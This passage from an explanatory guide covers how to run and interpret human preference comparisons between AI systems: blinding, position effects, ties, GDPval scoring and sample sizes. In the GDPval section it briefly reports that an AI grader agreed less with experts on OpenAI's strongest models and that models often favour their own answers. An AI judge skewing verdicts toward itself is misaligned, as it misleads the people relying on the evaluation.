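The easiest fix is to remove names from filenames, document properties and page headers. Haverals and Martin also deleted chatbot remarks such as "Here is the rewritten version:" and never mentioned AI to people in the blinded condition. Zhu and colleagues instead asked raters in their unlabelled condition to guess which text was human before choosing the better one, so all of them were thinking about the source when they judged.

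It is better to ask raters to guess the systems after the last comparison, with "no idea" as an option, and to ask what they based their guesses on. Researchers can then calculate the win rate separately for raters who guessed correctly, guessed wrongly or had no idea. If system A leads by a similar margin among raters who had no idea, recognition is unlikely to explain its lead.

A lead that appears only among raters who guessed the source correctly is harder to interpret. Recognizing the system may have led them to prefer its answer, or they may have preferred the answer first and then credited it to the famous system because they expected that system to be better. *A moral Turing test* recorded both a guess and a level of agreement for each justification, so researchers can compare the believed source with the real one. That comparison can't show whether the guess or the preference came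 first. Researchers can establish the order by assigning source labels at random, because they then decide what each rater is told.

Standardising the format hides the source better, but it can remove part of what raters are supposed to judge. In GDPval, Claude Opus 4.1 did especially well on document formatting and slide layout. Converting every document to plain text would have made Claude harder to recognise, but it would also have erased one of its strengths. It would also have removed GPT-5's black squares, which could reveal the source but which a client would have received with the file. If the claim is about legal reasoning, a common template makes sense. If it is about finished documents, raters should see them as the system delivers them, and the researchers should accept some risk of recognition.

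Length is a similar problem. Zhu and colleagues instructed the models to match the length of the human texts, which averaged 36 words, but the AI summaries still averaged 44. Shortening them to match would have removed a clue to their source, and possibly some useful information.

The experimenters should also be blind where possible. Someone who knows which system is which may clean up one system's outputs more carefully, or find more reasons to exclude raters who voted against it. A colleague can replace the names with codes and keep the key until the exclusions and the main analysis are settled. Zhu and colleagues rejected responses completed in under 20 seconds, a rule that gives the same result whoever applies it, but they also checked the quality of workers' answers by hand. Manual checks like this are safest when the checker cannot see the condition or the source of the preferred text.

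### People use products with the labels on

One objection to blinding is that people don't normally use products blind. Customers know whose chatbot they are using, and readers may know that AI wrote a story. If the label makes readers enjoy the story less, that is part of their experience. A publisher that must disclose its use of AI would learn more from the correctly labelled result in Haverals and Martin's experiment, where the AI passages won 47.8% of the time, than from the blinded result, where they won 55.3%.

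The objection is right about what a blinded result leaves out, but adding labels would not necessarily measure the experience of a product. Price, speed, the interface and habit also affect what people use, and two labelled texts on a screen include none of these.

What people say about labelled work can also differ from what they do. Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, gave 654 people a short story labelled as human or AI work and measured how much money and effort they would spend to finish reading it. The AI label lowered their ratings of the story but not the money or time they were willing to spend. A labelled preference study would have recorded the lower ratings and could easily have overstated the effect on demand.

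Labelled results may also go out of date faster, because opinions of AI and of particular companies change while a text stays the same. According to the paper on the 16 disclosure experiments, it is an open question whether the penalty will last.

A claim that one system writes better answers therefore needs a blinded comparison, while a claim that customers will prefer the product needs a labelled one and, ideally, evidence of what people choose to use or buy. Running both blinded and labelled conditions, with different raters in each, would show how much the preference depends on the name. This is hard for a small study, because splitting its raters between two conditions leaves each with half the judgments.

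## Why randomise which output comes first?

Even when raters don't know the source, one output has to appear on the left or play first, and some raters will favour an output because of its place. Randomising the order stops this position effect from helping one system more than the other.

In the invented example, A won 75% of the decisive judgments when it was on the left and 55% when it was on the right. A study that always put A on the left would report a win rate of 75%. With A on each side equally often, the win rate is 65%. Adding raters would not correct the 75%, because they would all see A on the left, where it wins more often.

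### How large are position effects in people?

The order effect can be small when raters compare carefully. In *Same Words, Different Judgments*, Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026) had people rate pairs of chatbot responses from 1 to 100, as either text or speech, with the responses presented one after the other in counterbalanced order. Across 94 participants, the second response scored 2.6 points higher on average (95% interval 0.6 to 4.7), with no clear difference between text and speech. When raters named a winner, their scores for the two responses differed by an average of 41.7 points for text and 27.9 for speech. A 2.6-point shift would rarely reverse a preference that strong, but it could change the winner when the scores are close.

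Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, found a similar lean in a large set of human preferences for training AI models. Annotators preferred the second response in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%, and most of this 5.1-point gap came from slight preferences. The researchers suggest that annotators may have favoured what they read last, or that stronger models may have written more of the second responses. Helpfulness scores leaned the same way, but the same annotators gave them with both responses in view, so either cause could explain those scores too. If the researchers had randomised the order, stronger models could have written more of the second responses only by chance.

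The lean was far larger in *Copilot Arena* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a tool that programmers used during their own work. It showed them two AI code completions, one above the other, and counted accepting one as a vote. Although the order was random, users accepted the top completion 86% of the time. Accepting the top one took one key, and accepting the bottom one took two. The researchers doubted that users were pressing the easier key automatically, because users took a median of 6 seconds to accept the top completion and 9 seconds to accept the bottom one. But users may have spent those 6 seconds reading the top completion, found it good enough and ignored the other. Some may also have expected the better completion to come first, as programmers did in *Grounded Copilot* (2022), a study of people using GitHub's coding assistant.

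In taste tests, the direction of the order effect can depend on the product. In *Effects of Test Location and Sample Number on the Liking Ratings* (Yoon, Kwak and colleagues, 2023), young Korean women scored almond drinks and vegan ramen on a nine-point scale. In the laboratory, one almond drink averaged between 5.8 and 7.3 depending on its position, and scored highest when it came last. One ramen averaged 7.3 when it came first and 5.4 when it came fifth. At home, where people tasted only one sample a day, order had no significant effect on either product.

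*In the real world, people prefer their last whisky when tasting options* (Quigley-McBride, Franco and colleagues, 2018) analysed 136 tastings of seven whiskies each. Tasters rated the last whisky highest, even after the researchers adjusted for alcohol content and age. But the shop's manager had chosen the order, so the last whisky may also have been better in ways that the records did not capture. The paper also describes an experiment without this problem, in which people tasted five glasses of wine from the same bottle and generally preferred the first or the last.

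According to Quigley-McBride and colleagues, people usually favour the first item when there are fewer than four. Broukhim and colleagues found the opposite with two items. Researchers therefore can't assume in advance which position people will favour, or apply a standard correction to a study that always used the same order.

Order can also strongly affect AI judges. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), they gave the same verdict in only 64.8% of comparisons on average when the two outputs swapped places.

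### Random placement, counterbalancing and both orders

The simplest protection is to toss a coin for every judgment. This favours neither system on average, but in a small study one system can still appear on the left much more often by chance. In the invented example, A's win rate rises by 2 points for every extra 10% of judgments in which it is on the left. With 320 tosses, the imbalance would usually move the win rate by about one point at most. With 20 tosses, A could easily be on the left 13 times, which would raise its expected win rate from 65% to 68%.

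The number of tosses also matters. If researchers toss once per prompt and show all ten raters the same order, the 400 judgments in the example depend on only 40 tosses. A might then be on the left for most of the prompts it handles well, making it hard to separate the effect of the side from the effect of the prompt.

Counterbalancing sets in advance how often each system's output appears on each side. With ten raters and 40 prompts, five raters can see A on the left for each prompt while the other five see it on the right, and every rater can see A on the left for 20 prompts. Researchers should still randomly assign which raters see which order for each prompt, because a regular pattern such as left, right, left, right could help raters work out which system is which.

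*Open-Form Geometric Style Transfer* used four editions of its questionnaire. The researchers showed their own system's output as result A in exactly half of the questions in each edition and mirrored the sides between editions. Each participant answered one edition, so the sides balance for an individual question only if the mirrored editions get equal numbers of answers. Excluding raters can upset this balance, so it is worth rechecking afterwards.

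Researchers can also show the same rater the same pair in both orders. This shows which answers change with position, but it doubles the work, and raters may remember their earlier answers. *Dynamic Commonsense Coordination for Empathetic Response Generation* (2026) counted a system as the winner only if AI evaluators preferred it in both orders, and treated every other result as a tie. The same rule would also work for human raters.

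A rater may reverse their answer when the order is swapped even if position has no effect on them. Suppose a rater is unaffected by position but inconsistent, and has a 70% chance of picking A at each showing, independent of the other. Over two showings, the rater will pick A twice 49% of the time, B twice 9% of the time and each system once 42% of the time. Under the strict rule, which treats those split results as ties, A's win rate among decisive results would be 49/58, or 84%, compared with 70% for single judgments. Counting each tie as half a win would bring it back to 70%.

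Inconsistency of this kind can't reverse more than half of the pairs on average, as *Who Judges Matters* (2026) explains, so a higher reversal rate points to a habit of choosing by position. A lower rate could come from either inconsistency or that habit. For a small study, it is usually better to repeat only some pairs and use the remaining judgments for new prompts or raters.

### Adjusting for position

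In 1977 the statisticians Roger Davidson and Robert Beaver published a way to include order in the Bradley–Terry model. In log-odds form, it adds one term:

ln [ P(A wins) / P(B wins) ] = ln s_A − ln s_B + δz

Here s_A and s_B are the strengths of systems A and B, δ is the bonus for being on the left, and z is 1 when A is on the left and −1 when A is on the right.

The same equation describes home advantage in sport. *Bradley-Terry Models in R* (2025), the guide to a statistics package, applies it to baseball results and estimates a home bonus of 0.30. This multiplies the home team's odds by 1.35, so a team would win about 57% of home games against an equally strong opponent.

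In the invented example, A's odds of winning are 120 to 40 when shown on the left and 88 to 72 when shown on the right. The log-odds are 1.10 and 0.20. Their midpoint, 0.65, is the difference in strength, and half the distance between them, 0.45, is the left bonus. Without the bonus, A's log-odds would be 0.65, giving an adjusted win rate of 65.7%.

The adjusted win rate of 65.7% is very close to the plain 65% because the placement was already balanced. The adjustment matters more when placement is unbalanced. If A had been on the left in 80% of the judgments, with the same results on each side, the plain win rate would be 71%, but the adjusted one would still be 65.7%. If A had always been on the left, the adjustment would be impossible, because the data would show only that the strength difference and the bonus add up to 1.10. That total could come from a much better system or a large bonus.

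To make this adjustment, researchers have to record each output's position with every judgment. The basic model also assumes that the bonus is the same for every rater and prompt, which is unlikely to be exactly true.

The model can also handle ties. *LLMAdBench* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used a version with a separate tie term for 18,576 human judgments about where an advertisement should appear in a chatbot's answer.

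### What randomisation leaves behind

Randomisation removes the advantage for one system, but it does not remove the judgments that raters made by position. Suppose raters decide a share q of judgments by position alone, and A wins a share p of the rest. With balanced placement, each system gets half of the position-based judgments, so

observed win rate = (1 − q)p + q/2

Suppose A wins 70% of the judgments that raters make by comparing the outputs (p), and raters base 30% of all judgments on position (q). Out of 100 judgments, A wins 49 of the 70 based on comparison and, because the order is randomised, 15 of the 30 based on position. The observed win rate is therefore 64%, and A's margin over 50% shrinks from 20 points to 14. The number of judgments needed to detect a preference grows roughly with the inverse square of this margin, so the study needs about twice as many as it would if raters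 always compared the outputs.

This formula gives a different estimate for the invented example. If all position-based choices went to the left, A's win rate would be q + (1 − q)p on the left and (1 − q)p on the right. These rates are 75% and 55%, so q is the difference, 20%, and p is 55/80, or about 69%. The Davidson–Beaver model gives 65.7% for the same data because, in that model, position slightly affects every judgment rather than fully deciding some of them. The totals alone aren't enough to tell which assumption is closer to the truth.

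The nudging model also predicts some dilution. *OSCAR* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows that balanced placement multiplies the log-odds by about 1 − D² when the outputs are close in quality. D is the difference between how often a judge picks each position when the outputs are equally good. The paper derives this for AI judges, but the mathematics is the same for people. In the invented example, the left output would win 61% of comparisons between equally good outputs, so D is 0.22 and the log-odds shrink by only about 5%.

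The dilution can be much stronger in a case like Copilot Arena. Chi and colleagues estimated model strengths without a position term, and their estimates imply that the best of their ten models would beat the worst only about 55.5% of the time. Users chose the top completion 86% of the time. If that preference came from users who decided by position alone, q would be 72%, and the best model would have won about 70% of the remaining votes. Under the nudging model, the adjusted figure is only about 61%. Under both models, the plain win rate understates how clearly users preferred the better model when they compared the completions. With q at 72%, a study would also need about 13 times as many votes as one without position-based choices.

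Position habits can dilute a study's results even when its totals show no position effect. If some raters always choose the left output and an equal number always choose the right, the two sides win equally often, but none of these raters is comparing the outputs. Checking each rater's choices by side, or repeating some pairs with the sides swapped, would expose the habit. More randomisation would not reduce it, but better instructions, buttons that are equally easy to press and fewer trials might.

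### The order of the trials

The order in which raters see the pairs can also affect their judgments, and balancing the sides does not correct for this. Raters may tire, get better at the task or carry an impression from one pair to the next. Fatigue affects both outputs in a pair, so it does not directly favour either system, but it can make late judgments noisier. If all raters see the prompts in the same order, they judge the same prompts when they are tired, and a system that does well on those prompts may lose part of its lead. Shuffling the prompts separately for each rater spreads the effect over all prompts.

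Broukhim and colleagues found no drift in average ratings over 20 trials, although participants worked faster as they went on. They interpret the faster pace as growing efficiency rather than falling effort. The stable average only partly supports this interpretation, because careless ratings that are sometimes too high and sometimes too low would leave it unchanged. The result also does not rule out fatigue in longer sessions, such as the 40 trials in the invented example.

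Carry-over from one trial to the next is a separate problem. An unusually good pair may make the next one look weak, and a rater who has just seen a system's output may recognise its style in the next trial. *Open-Form Geometric Style Transfer* reduced this risk by never using the same baseline in two consecutive questions. Ai and colleagues shuffled the tasks but never showed the same advertised product or brand twice in a row.

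In laboratory sessions with four or five samples, Yoon and colleagues used a Williams Latin square, a set of serving orders that balances each sample's position and which sample comes before it. This is impractical for 40 prompts and ten raters, so a shuffle with a rule against close repeats is a reasonable substitute. Breaks may also help, since order had no significant effect when people tasted one sample a day at home. But those people also prepared the food themselves and could eat as they normally would, so the longer gap may not be the only reason.

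## How is a win rate computed, and what do ties do to it?

In the invented example, A won 208 of the 400 judgments, B won 112 and 80 were ties. Researchers could correctly report A's win rate as 52%, 62%, 65% or 72%, depending on how they count the ties.

| Version | Calculation for A | A | B | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wins over all judgments | 208 / 400 | 52% | 28% | how often raters chose the system |
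| Ties as half a win | (208 + 40) / 400 | 62% | 38% | how often it would win if a coin toss settled each tie |
| Ties dropped | 208 / 320 | 65% | 35% | how often it won when a rater named a winner |
| Wins plus ties | (208 + 80) / 400 | 72% | 48% | how often it did at least as well as the other |
| Net win rate | (208 − 112) / 400 | +24 points | −24 points | how much more often it won than lost |

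The best way to count ties depends on the decision. A company that could save money by switching from system B to system A needs to know how often A is at least as good, so wins plus ties is a suitable measure. A researcher who claims that A is better needs to compare wins with losses, which wins plus ties doesn't do. If 30% of judgments were ties and the rest split evenly, both systems would score 65%. Counting only wins would give both 35%, which wrongly suggests that each one lost.

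The net win rate and the win rate that counts ties as half a win contain the same information, because either can be calculated from the other. Here, 50 plus half the net win rate of 24 gives 62%. Dropping the ties divides the 12-point lead over 50% by the share of decisive judgments, 0.8, which gives a preference margin of 15 points. The more ties there are, the more this magnifies a lead. Suppose 100 comparisons produce 90 ties, eight wins for A and two for B. A's win rate is 8% if ties count as losses, 53% if they count as half a win, 80% if they are dropped and 98% if they count as wins.

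### Comparing win rates between papers

Readers can compare win rates from two papers only if both treat ties the same way. Suppose one paper reports 52% for system A, counting only wins, and another reports 60% for system C against the same rival, counting wins plus ties. If 20% of the comparisons in each paper were ties, A won 52% and lost 28%, while C won 40% and lost 40%, so A did better even though C's reported rate is higher.

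A reader who knows the share of ties can convert one version of the win rate into another. If A's wins plus ties are 72% and ties are 20%, then A won 52% and lost 28%, and the reader can calculate the other versions from those figures. Without the tie share, the reader knows only that A lost 28% of the time and won somewhere between 0% and 72%. A forced-choice result can't be converted, because nobody recorded which raters would have called a tie.

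A "lead" is just as ambiguous. A is 24 points ahead of B, but its win rate is 12 points above 50% if ties count as half a win and 15 points above 50% if ties are dropped.

### Pooled judgments and majority votes

The figures so far pool all the judgments, so each judgment counts equally, whatever prompt or rater it came from. Some researchers instead take a majority vote among the raters on each prompt and report the share of prompts that a system wins.

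Suppose each rater independently prefers A with probability 60% on every prompt. The expected pooled win rate is 60%. If a majority of three raters decides each prompt, A wins when all three choose it (0.6³, or 21.6%) or exactly two do (3 × 0.6² × 0.4, or 43.2%), so it wins 64.8% of prompts on average. With five raters it wins 68.3%, and with nine, 73.3%. A is no better in these cases, and its win rate rises only because more people vote on each prompt.

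A majority vote can also lower the rate. If each rater has a 90% chance of preferring A on half of the prompts and a 30% chance on the other half, the pooled rate is again 60%, but a majority of three gives 59.4% and a majority of five gives 57.7%. As the number of raters grows, the rate approaches 50%, because A wins nearly every prompt in the first half and almost none in the second.

Pooling all the votes and taking a majority vote on each prompt can produce different winners. Suppose 55% of people prefer A on each of 24 prompts, but only 20% prefer it on each of the other 16. A's pooled win rate is 41%, so B wins. With enough raters, A would win the majority vote on 24 of the 40 prompts, or 60%.

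Pooling estimates how likely a random person is to prefer A on a random prompt, which matters to someone choosing a system for many users. A majority vote estimates the share of prompts on which most people prefer A, which may suit a publisher who must pick one version of each text for all readers. A paper that uses a majority vote should report how many raters voted on each prompt and how it handled even splits. If ten raters each prefer A with probability 60%, they would split five to five on about 20% of prompts, even if no rater called a tie.

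Pooling all judgments gives more weight to prompts that received more of them. If ten raters all choose A on one prompt and two raters both choose B on another, A's pooled win rate is 83%, while the average of its win rates on the two prompts is 50%. Averaging by prompt is usually safer when the number of judgments differs only because of who was available.

### GDPval: AI work against professionals' work

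GDPval is a prominent benchmark where the treatment of ties affects what a score means. Patwardhan and colleagues at OpenAI built it around 44 mainly computer-based occupations with large total wages, chosen from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience turned real work into tasks, each with a finished deliverable for comparison. In one task, a concierge at a private golf club in Hawaii has to produce an illustrated guide to handling reservations. A task takes a professional about seven hours on average.

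The full set has 1,320 tasks, and the published results use 220 of them, five per occupation. Experts in the same occupation ranked unlabelled deliverables and justified their rankings in writing, though they may have recognised some deliverables by style. Every model attempted each task three times and three experts graded each attempt, which makes nine comparisons per task and 1,980 per model. Each comparison took over an hour on average, so testing one model took around 2,000 hours of expert time.

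Claude Opus 4.1 had the best result in 2025, winning or tying 47.6% of comparisons, while experts preferred the human deliverable in the other 52.4%. The paper's text describes this result as "just over half the tasks", while OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) describes it as "just under half the tasks". The announcement is right that the figure is below half, but the figure is a share of graded deliverables, not tasks. Counting the tasks on which Claude usually matched the professional would require a vote or an average for each task.

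#### Where parity lies

A model exactly as good as the professionals would win as often as it loses. If t percent of comparisons are ties, its wins plus ties would total 50 + t/2 percent, which is above 50% whenever there are any ties. With 20% ties, a model whose wins plus ties total 50% has won 30% of comparisons and lost 50%.

In a later summary for ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, Patwardhan and colleagues wrote that several models had passed the "50% parity line" and that the best reached roughly 74% wins plus ties. A model just above that line can still lose more often than it wins, because ties are counted with wins. The best model lost about 26% of comparisons, so it won more often than it lost unless about 48% or more of comparisons were ties.

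#### Ties and the time saved

An appendix to the paper defines a model's win rate as how often experts rated its deliverable better than the human one, and gives 39.0% for GPT-5. Taken literally, this definition leaves out ties, so the figure is not comparable with Claude's 47.6%. Ties could account for some or all of the 8.6-point gap.

The appendix uses this rate to estimate how much time a professional would save by trying the model first and redoing the task if the result was worse than their own work would be:

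expected time = M + R + (1 − w)H

The expected time is M + R + (1 − w) × H, where M is the model's working time, R is the time to review its deliverable, w is the win rate and H is the time the professional needs to do the task unaided. On average, H was 404 minutes and R was 109. GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes and had a win rate of about 0.39, so the expected time is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes, which is 1.12 times as fast as working alone.

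In this estimate, ties should count as successes, because a professional has no reason to redo work as good as their own. If another 10% of comparisons were ties, the expected time would fall by a further 40 minutes, to about 320 minutes. If the 39.0% already includes ties despite the definition, the original estimate doesn't change.

#### How far the experts agreed

Patwardhan and colleagues report 71% agreement between experts. They scored a win for the model as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0, and calculated agreement as 1 minus the absolute difference between two experts' scores. If one expert called a tie and the other named a winner, the pair got half credit, so the 71% is not the share of deliverables on which two experts gave the same answer.

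Two experts choosing by coin toss would agree 50% of the time, but chance agreement is higher when the results are one-sided. If each expert independently favoured the model in only one comparison in eight, with no ties, they would agree 78% of the time. Agreement was highest for the weakest models, whose work usually lost, so the 71% agreement rate partly reflects which models were tested.

The researchers had other experts re-rate tasks that GPT-5 had lost. In 23% of these ratings, the new expert thought GPT-5's work was better. The most common verdict was that its work was acceptable but weaker, and in about 29% of ratings the expert judged it bad or catastrophic. These results don't justify raising GPT-5's win rate, because the researchers rechecked only its losses. If experts had also re-rated its wins, they would probably have overturned some of those too.

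#### Later scores

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026), published in April, listed these scores under the label "wins or ties":

| Model | Wins plus ties | Losses |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | 15.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.0% | 17.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 80.3% | 19.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.3% | 32.7% |

The change since 2025 is large however one treats ties. The best model in 2025 lost 52.4% of its comparisons, while GPT-5.5, the best in April 2026, lost 15.1%. Even if 40% of GPT-5.5's comparisons were ties, it would have won 44.9%. Smaller gaps are less certain. GPT-5.5's loss rate was 1.9 percentage points lower than GPT-5.4's, but it could also have won less often if it tied more.

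The April announcement does not state whether people or software did the grading. In 2025 Patwardhan and colleagues built an automated grader based on GPT-5, which agreed with the human experts 66% of the time on the same half-credit scale. It agreed with them less when it judged the stronger OpenAI models, and the researchers point to evidence that models often favour their own answers. The grader was less reliable than the experts, so OpenAI did not use it in their place at that time. If software graded the 2026 comparisons, the switch from human experts could account for part of the change since 2025.

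The results tables in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch page for a model released in September 2026, don't include GDPval, but the company still uses the benchmark. OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* (2026), published in December, reports that larger gains on GDPval were associated with faster growth in business use of the company's most capable models. The correlation was 0.34 across 19 types of department, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Business Requests to Frontier Reasoning Models Tripled in Seven Months* (2026). With only 19 data points, two unrelated quantities would show a correlation at least this far from zero about 15% of the time.

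Published GDPval figures for the same model can differ. The research organisation Epoch AI takes its data from the public leaderboard, which reports both wins and wins plus ties. Epoch AI shows wins by default. The testing firm Artificial Analysis rates models on its own version, GDPval-AA, using the Elo scale, a points system from chess. Its *All evaluations* puts Claude Opus 5.5 first with 1866 points, ahead of Muse Wonder Full with 1857. On the usual Elo scale, that nine-point lead gives Claude Opus 5.5 an expected win rate of 51.3% against Muse Wonder Full, but it does not show how often either model would beat a professional.

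### What does a tie mean?

On GDPval's form, a tie meant the AI deliverable was "as good as" the human one. But raters can call a tie for different reasons. One may see no difference between two answers. Another may see large differences that cancel out, because one answer is more thorough and the other is easier to follow. A third may be tired and want to move on.

If two systems tie because their outputs are indistinguishable, a buyer can choose the cheaper one and nobody will notice. If they tie because their differences balance out on average, some users will probably care a lot about which one they get, and it may be worth offering both. The usual formulas treat these cases alike. Asking raters for a short reason whenever they call a tie would help separate them.

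People also report preferences between identical items. In *Consumers report preferences when they should not*, Marchisano and colleagues (2003) gave more than 2,000 consumers identical samples. When the form had a single "no preference" option, about 30% chose it and roughly 70% named a favourite.

A pair like this is called a placebo pair. One explanation for the result is Thurstone's idea that impressions fluctuate, so two sips of the same drink may taste different. The setting may also contribute, because people who agree to take part in a preference test may expect a difference and feel they have failed if they don't find one.

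### Using placebo pairs as a reference level

Placebo pairs, in which the two items are identical, show how raters answer when neither item is better. If only 30% of raters call a tie on these pairs, then a tie rate of 20% on real pairs does not mean that the other 80% of judgments express a real preference.

Suppose the raters in the invented example had also judged placebo pairs, called 30% of them ties and split the rest evenly, and that a rater with a real preference always names a winner. The 80 ties would then have come from about 267 judgments without a real preference (80 / 0.3), which would also have produced about 93 wins for each system. Subtracting those wins from each system's total leaves about 115 real preferences for A and 19 for B.

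Under these assumptions, A would have 86% of the real preferences, but only a third of all judgments would express one. The plain 65% would understate how one-sided the real preferences were and would not show how rare they were. The 267 is an upper limit, because some of the ties probably come from raters with a slight preference.

We can't assume that the 30% from the consumer test applies to AI outputs, so each study needs its own placebo pairs. Exact copies work for sounds or videos played one after the other, but raters would notice that two short texts shown side by side are identical and might suspect a trick.

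For texts, researchers can instead show raters two outputs that the same system produced for the same prompt. The outputs differ, so a rater may rightly prefer one, but neither comes from a better system. If researchers randomly label one output "first" and the other "second", each label should therefore win about half of the decisive judgments. The tie rate on these pairs shows how often raters call a tie when the systems are equal. If the tie rate on the real pairs is about the same, the number of decisive judgments alone is no evidence that the systems differ, and any evidence that A is better has to come from how unevenly those judgments split.

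Showing raters two exact copies also measures the position effect directly, because if they choose the left one more often, quality cannot be the reason.

### What forced choice does to ties

If the raters in the invented example had been unable to call a tie, the 80 ties would have become wins for A or B. If they had guessed at random, each system would have gained 40 wins and A's rate would have been 62%, the same as counting each tie as half a win. If the ties had split in the same proportion as the decisive judgments, A would have gained 52 wins and its rate would have been 65%. The real figure could fall outside this range, because the tie option may also change how carefully people look.

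A forced-choice win rate of 62% can come from very different groups of raters. They may be divided, with 62% preferring A and 38% preferring B. Or most may be indifferent, with 24% preferring A and the other 76% guessing. If half of those guesses go to A, they add 38 points to the 24 and the rate is again 62%. Placebo pairs can't distinguish these cases under forced choice, because raters have to pick a winner there too. Asking raters how confident they are would help, as would giving some of them a tie option.

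### Models of ties

In 1970 the statistician Roger Davidson extended the Bradley–Terry model to include ties. His version adds one number, ν (nu), for how readily raters call them:

P(A wins) = s_A / D

P(B wins) = s_B / D

P(tie) = ν√(s_A · s_B) / D

where D = s_A + s_B + ν√(s_A · s_B), so that the three probabilities add up to 1. When ν is zero, ties disappear and the ordinary Bradley–Terry model remains. For a given ν, ties are most common between equally strong systems and become rarer as the gap grows.

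In the invented example, the ratio of strengths is 208/112, or 1.86. The tie number ν is 80 / √(208 × 112), or 0.52. With the same ν, two equally strong systems would tie in 21% of judgments, while a system nine times as strong as its rival would tie with it in 14%. Ties do not affect the ratio of strengths, so Davidson's model gives the same win rate as the version that drops them, with A beating B in 65% of decisive judgments.

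An earlier model, which P. V. Rao and Lawrence Kupper published in 1967, gives a different answer. It assumes that a rater names a winner only if the difference they perceive is larger than some threshold:

P(A wins) = s_A / (s_A + θs_B)

P(B wins) = s_B / (s_B + θs_A)

Here θ (theta) is at least 1, and a higher value means that raters need a larger difference to pick a winner. The probability left over after wins for A and B goes to ties. In the invented example, θ is 1.54 and the ratio of A's strength to B's is 1.67. Setting θ to 1 removes the threshold and gives A a win rate of 62.5%.

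The models differ in how the tied judgments would split if raters had to choose. In Rao and Kupper's model, raters declare a tie when they perceive little difference in either direction, so A would gain only about 42 of the 80. In Davidson's model, A would gain 52 if forcing a choice removed the tie option and left the odds between A and B unchanged. Dropping ties therefore assumes that undecided raters lean towards A as much as decided ones do, while counting each tie as half a win assumes that they don't lean either way.

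Researchers cannot tell which statistical model of ties is better from data on only two systems, because each model has two adjustable parameters and can match the shares of wins, losses and ties exactly. With three or more systems, the models predict different patterns of ties, so researchers can check which fits. Both basic models also use a single tie parameter for all raters. If a few cautious raters produce most of the ties, that parameter describes hardly any of the raters, so researchers should report how often each rater called a tie.

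## How many judgments are enough?

The number of judgments a study needs depends mainly on how small a difference it has to detect. If one system truly wins 70% of decisive judgments, the study needs about 66 of them to detect the preference reliably. If the system wins 55%, the study needs about 1,051. Both figures assume independent judgments, but judgments in small studies are rarely independent because a few raters judge the same few prompts.

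### The sample-size formula

Let p be A's true win rate among decisive judgments, and let δ, the preference margin, be p − 50%. The win rate observed in a sample of n independent judgments will differ from p by chance. The typical size of this difference, the standard error, is √(p(1 − p)/n), or about 1/(2√n) when p is near 50%.

At the usual 5% level, a result is significant if the observed win rate is more than 1.96 standard errors from 50%. If the true margin were exactly 1.96 standard errors, the observed rate would pass this threshold only half the time, because chance is as likely to lower it as to raise it. To pass 90% of the time, the true margin has to be another 1.28 standard errors larger. In general, for a significance level α and power 1 − β,

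δ = (z_{1−α/2} + z_{1−β}) / (2√n)

where z_q is the point on a standard bell curve with a share q of the area below it. Solving for n gives

n ≈ (z_{1−α/2} + z_{1−β})² / (4δ²)

For 90% power at the 5% level, this is about 2.63/δ².

| True win rate | Decisive judgments for 80% power | Decisive judgments for 90% power |
|---|---|---|
| 52% | 4,906 | 6,568 |
| 55% | 785 | 1,051 |
| 60% | 197 | 263 |
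| 65% | 88 | 117 |
| 70% | 50 | 66 |

Halving the margin quadruples the number of judgments needed. The formula counts only decisive judgments, so ties add to the total. If raters call a tie 20% of the time, getting 263 decisive judgments takes about 329 judgments in all. Any tendency to pick a response because of its position shrinks the margin and raises the number further.

### How close are real contests?

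*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (January 2026), by the independent researcher Wilson Lee, applied this formula to votes from Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena. Of the 34 model pairs with at least 200 decisive judgments, six (17.6%) had margins of 10 points or less. The median margin among those six was 7.2 points, which takes about 506 judgments to detect with 90% power. Margins of 10 points or less also appeared in 14.2% of comparisons in an image preference dataset and 41% in a code preference dataset.

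The median margin across all 34 Arena pairs was 32.1 points, a win rate of 82%, which takes only about 26 judgments to detect. These figures do not support the description in the paper's abstract of small margins as typical of most comparisons. However, some of the pairs matched a strong model with a weak one. A team comparing two versions of its own product will probably see a margin closer to those of the six near-ties.

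Lee also looked at MT-Bench, a curated set of test prompts for chatbots. For the same pairs of models, the variance in win rates between prompts was about 1.5 times smaller on MT-Bench than in Arena, and Lee concludes that curated prompts make differences easier to detect. Part of this gap may be an artefact, because almost every Arena prompt had only one vote per pair of models, so the randomness of a single vote counts as a difference between prompts. Near-ties were also about as common on MT-Bench (three of 15 pairs) as in Arena, and detecting their median margin of 3.7 points would take 1,878 judgments. Curating prompts may still help, but the result then applies to a narrower set of tasks.

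Moving judgments to the most revealing prompts helps even less. Lee simulated this by screening types of prompt, then assigning the remaining votes to the types with the clearest preferences. Average power rose only from 6.7% to 8.1% on the MT-Bench data and did not rise on the Arena data.

To choose δ, Lee suggests a pilot of 30 to 100 decisive judgments. In his example, a model wins 56% of 50 judgments, and the formula gives a budget of 731 judgments. But the 95% interval around that 56% runs from about 42% to 70%. If the true win rate were 70%, 66 judgments would be enough, and if it were 50%, there would be no preference to detect. It is safer to set δ to the smallest margin that would change a decision, and to use the pilot mainly to test the procedure and estimate how often raters call ties.

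### What underpowered studies get wrong

In *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) collected 117 rating-scale comparisons from 41 papers at a 2019 conference on language technology. In 69% of the comparisons, people rated 100 items or fewer, and the most common number of raters was three. The researchers then simulated studies of this size, using the variation between raters and between items in several large datasets. With three raters and 100 items, a typical study had adequate power only if one system was better by at least a fifth of the scale.

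Studies with low power also tend to exaggerate the preferences they detect. Card and colleagues give the example of a system that 65% of people prefer. A sample of 100 people detects this preference more than 80% of the time, but a sample of 25 detects it only about 30% of the time. With 25 people, an exact test needs at least 18 votes for the better system, or 72%, to reach significance. Every sample of 25 that correctly detects the preference therefore overstates it. If researchers publish only their significant results, readers will see exaggerated win rates.

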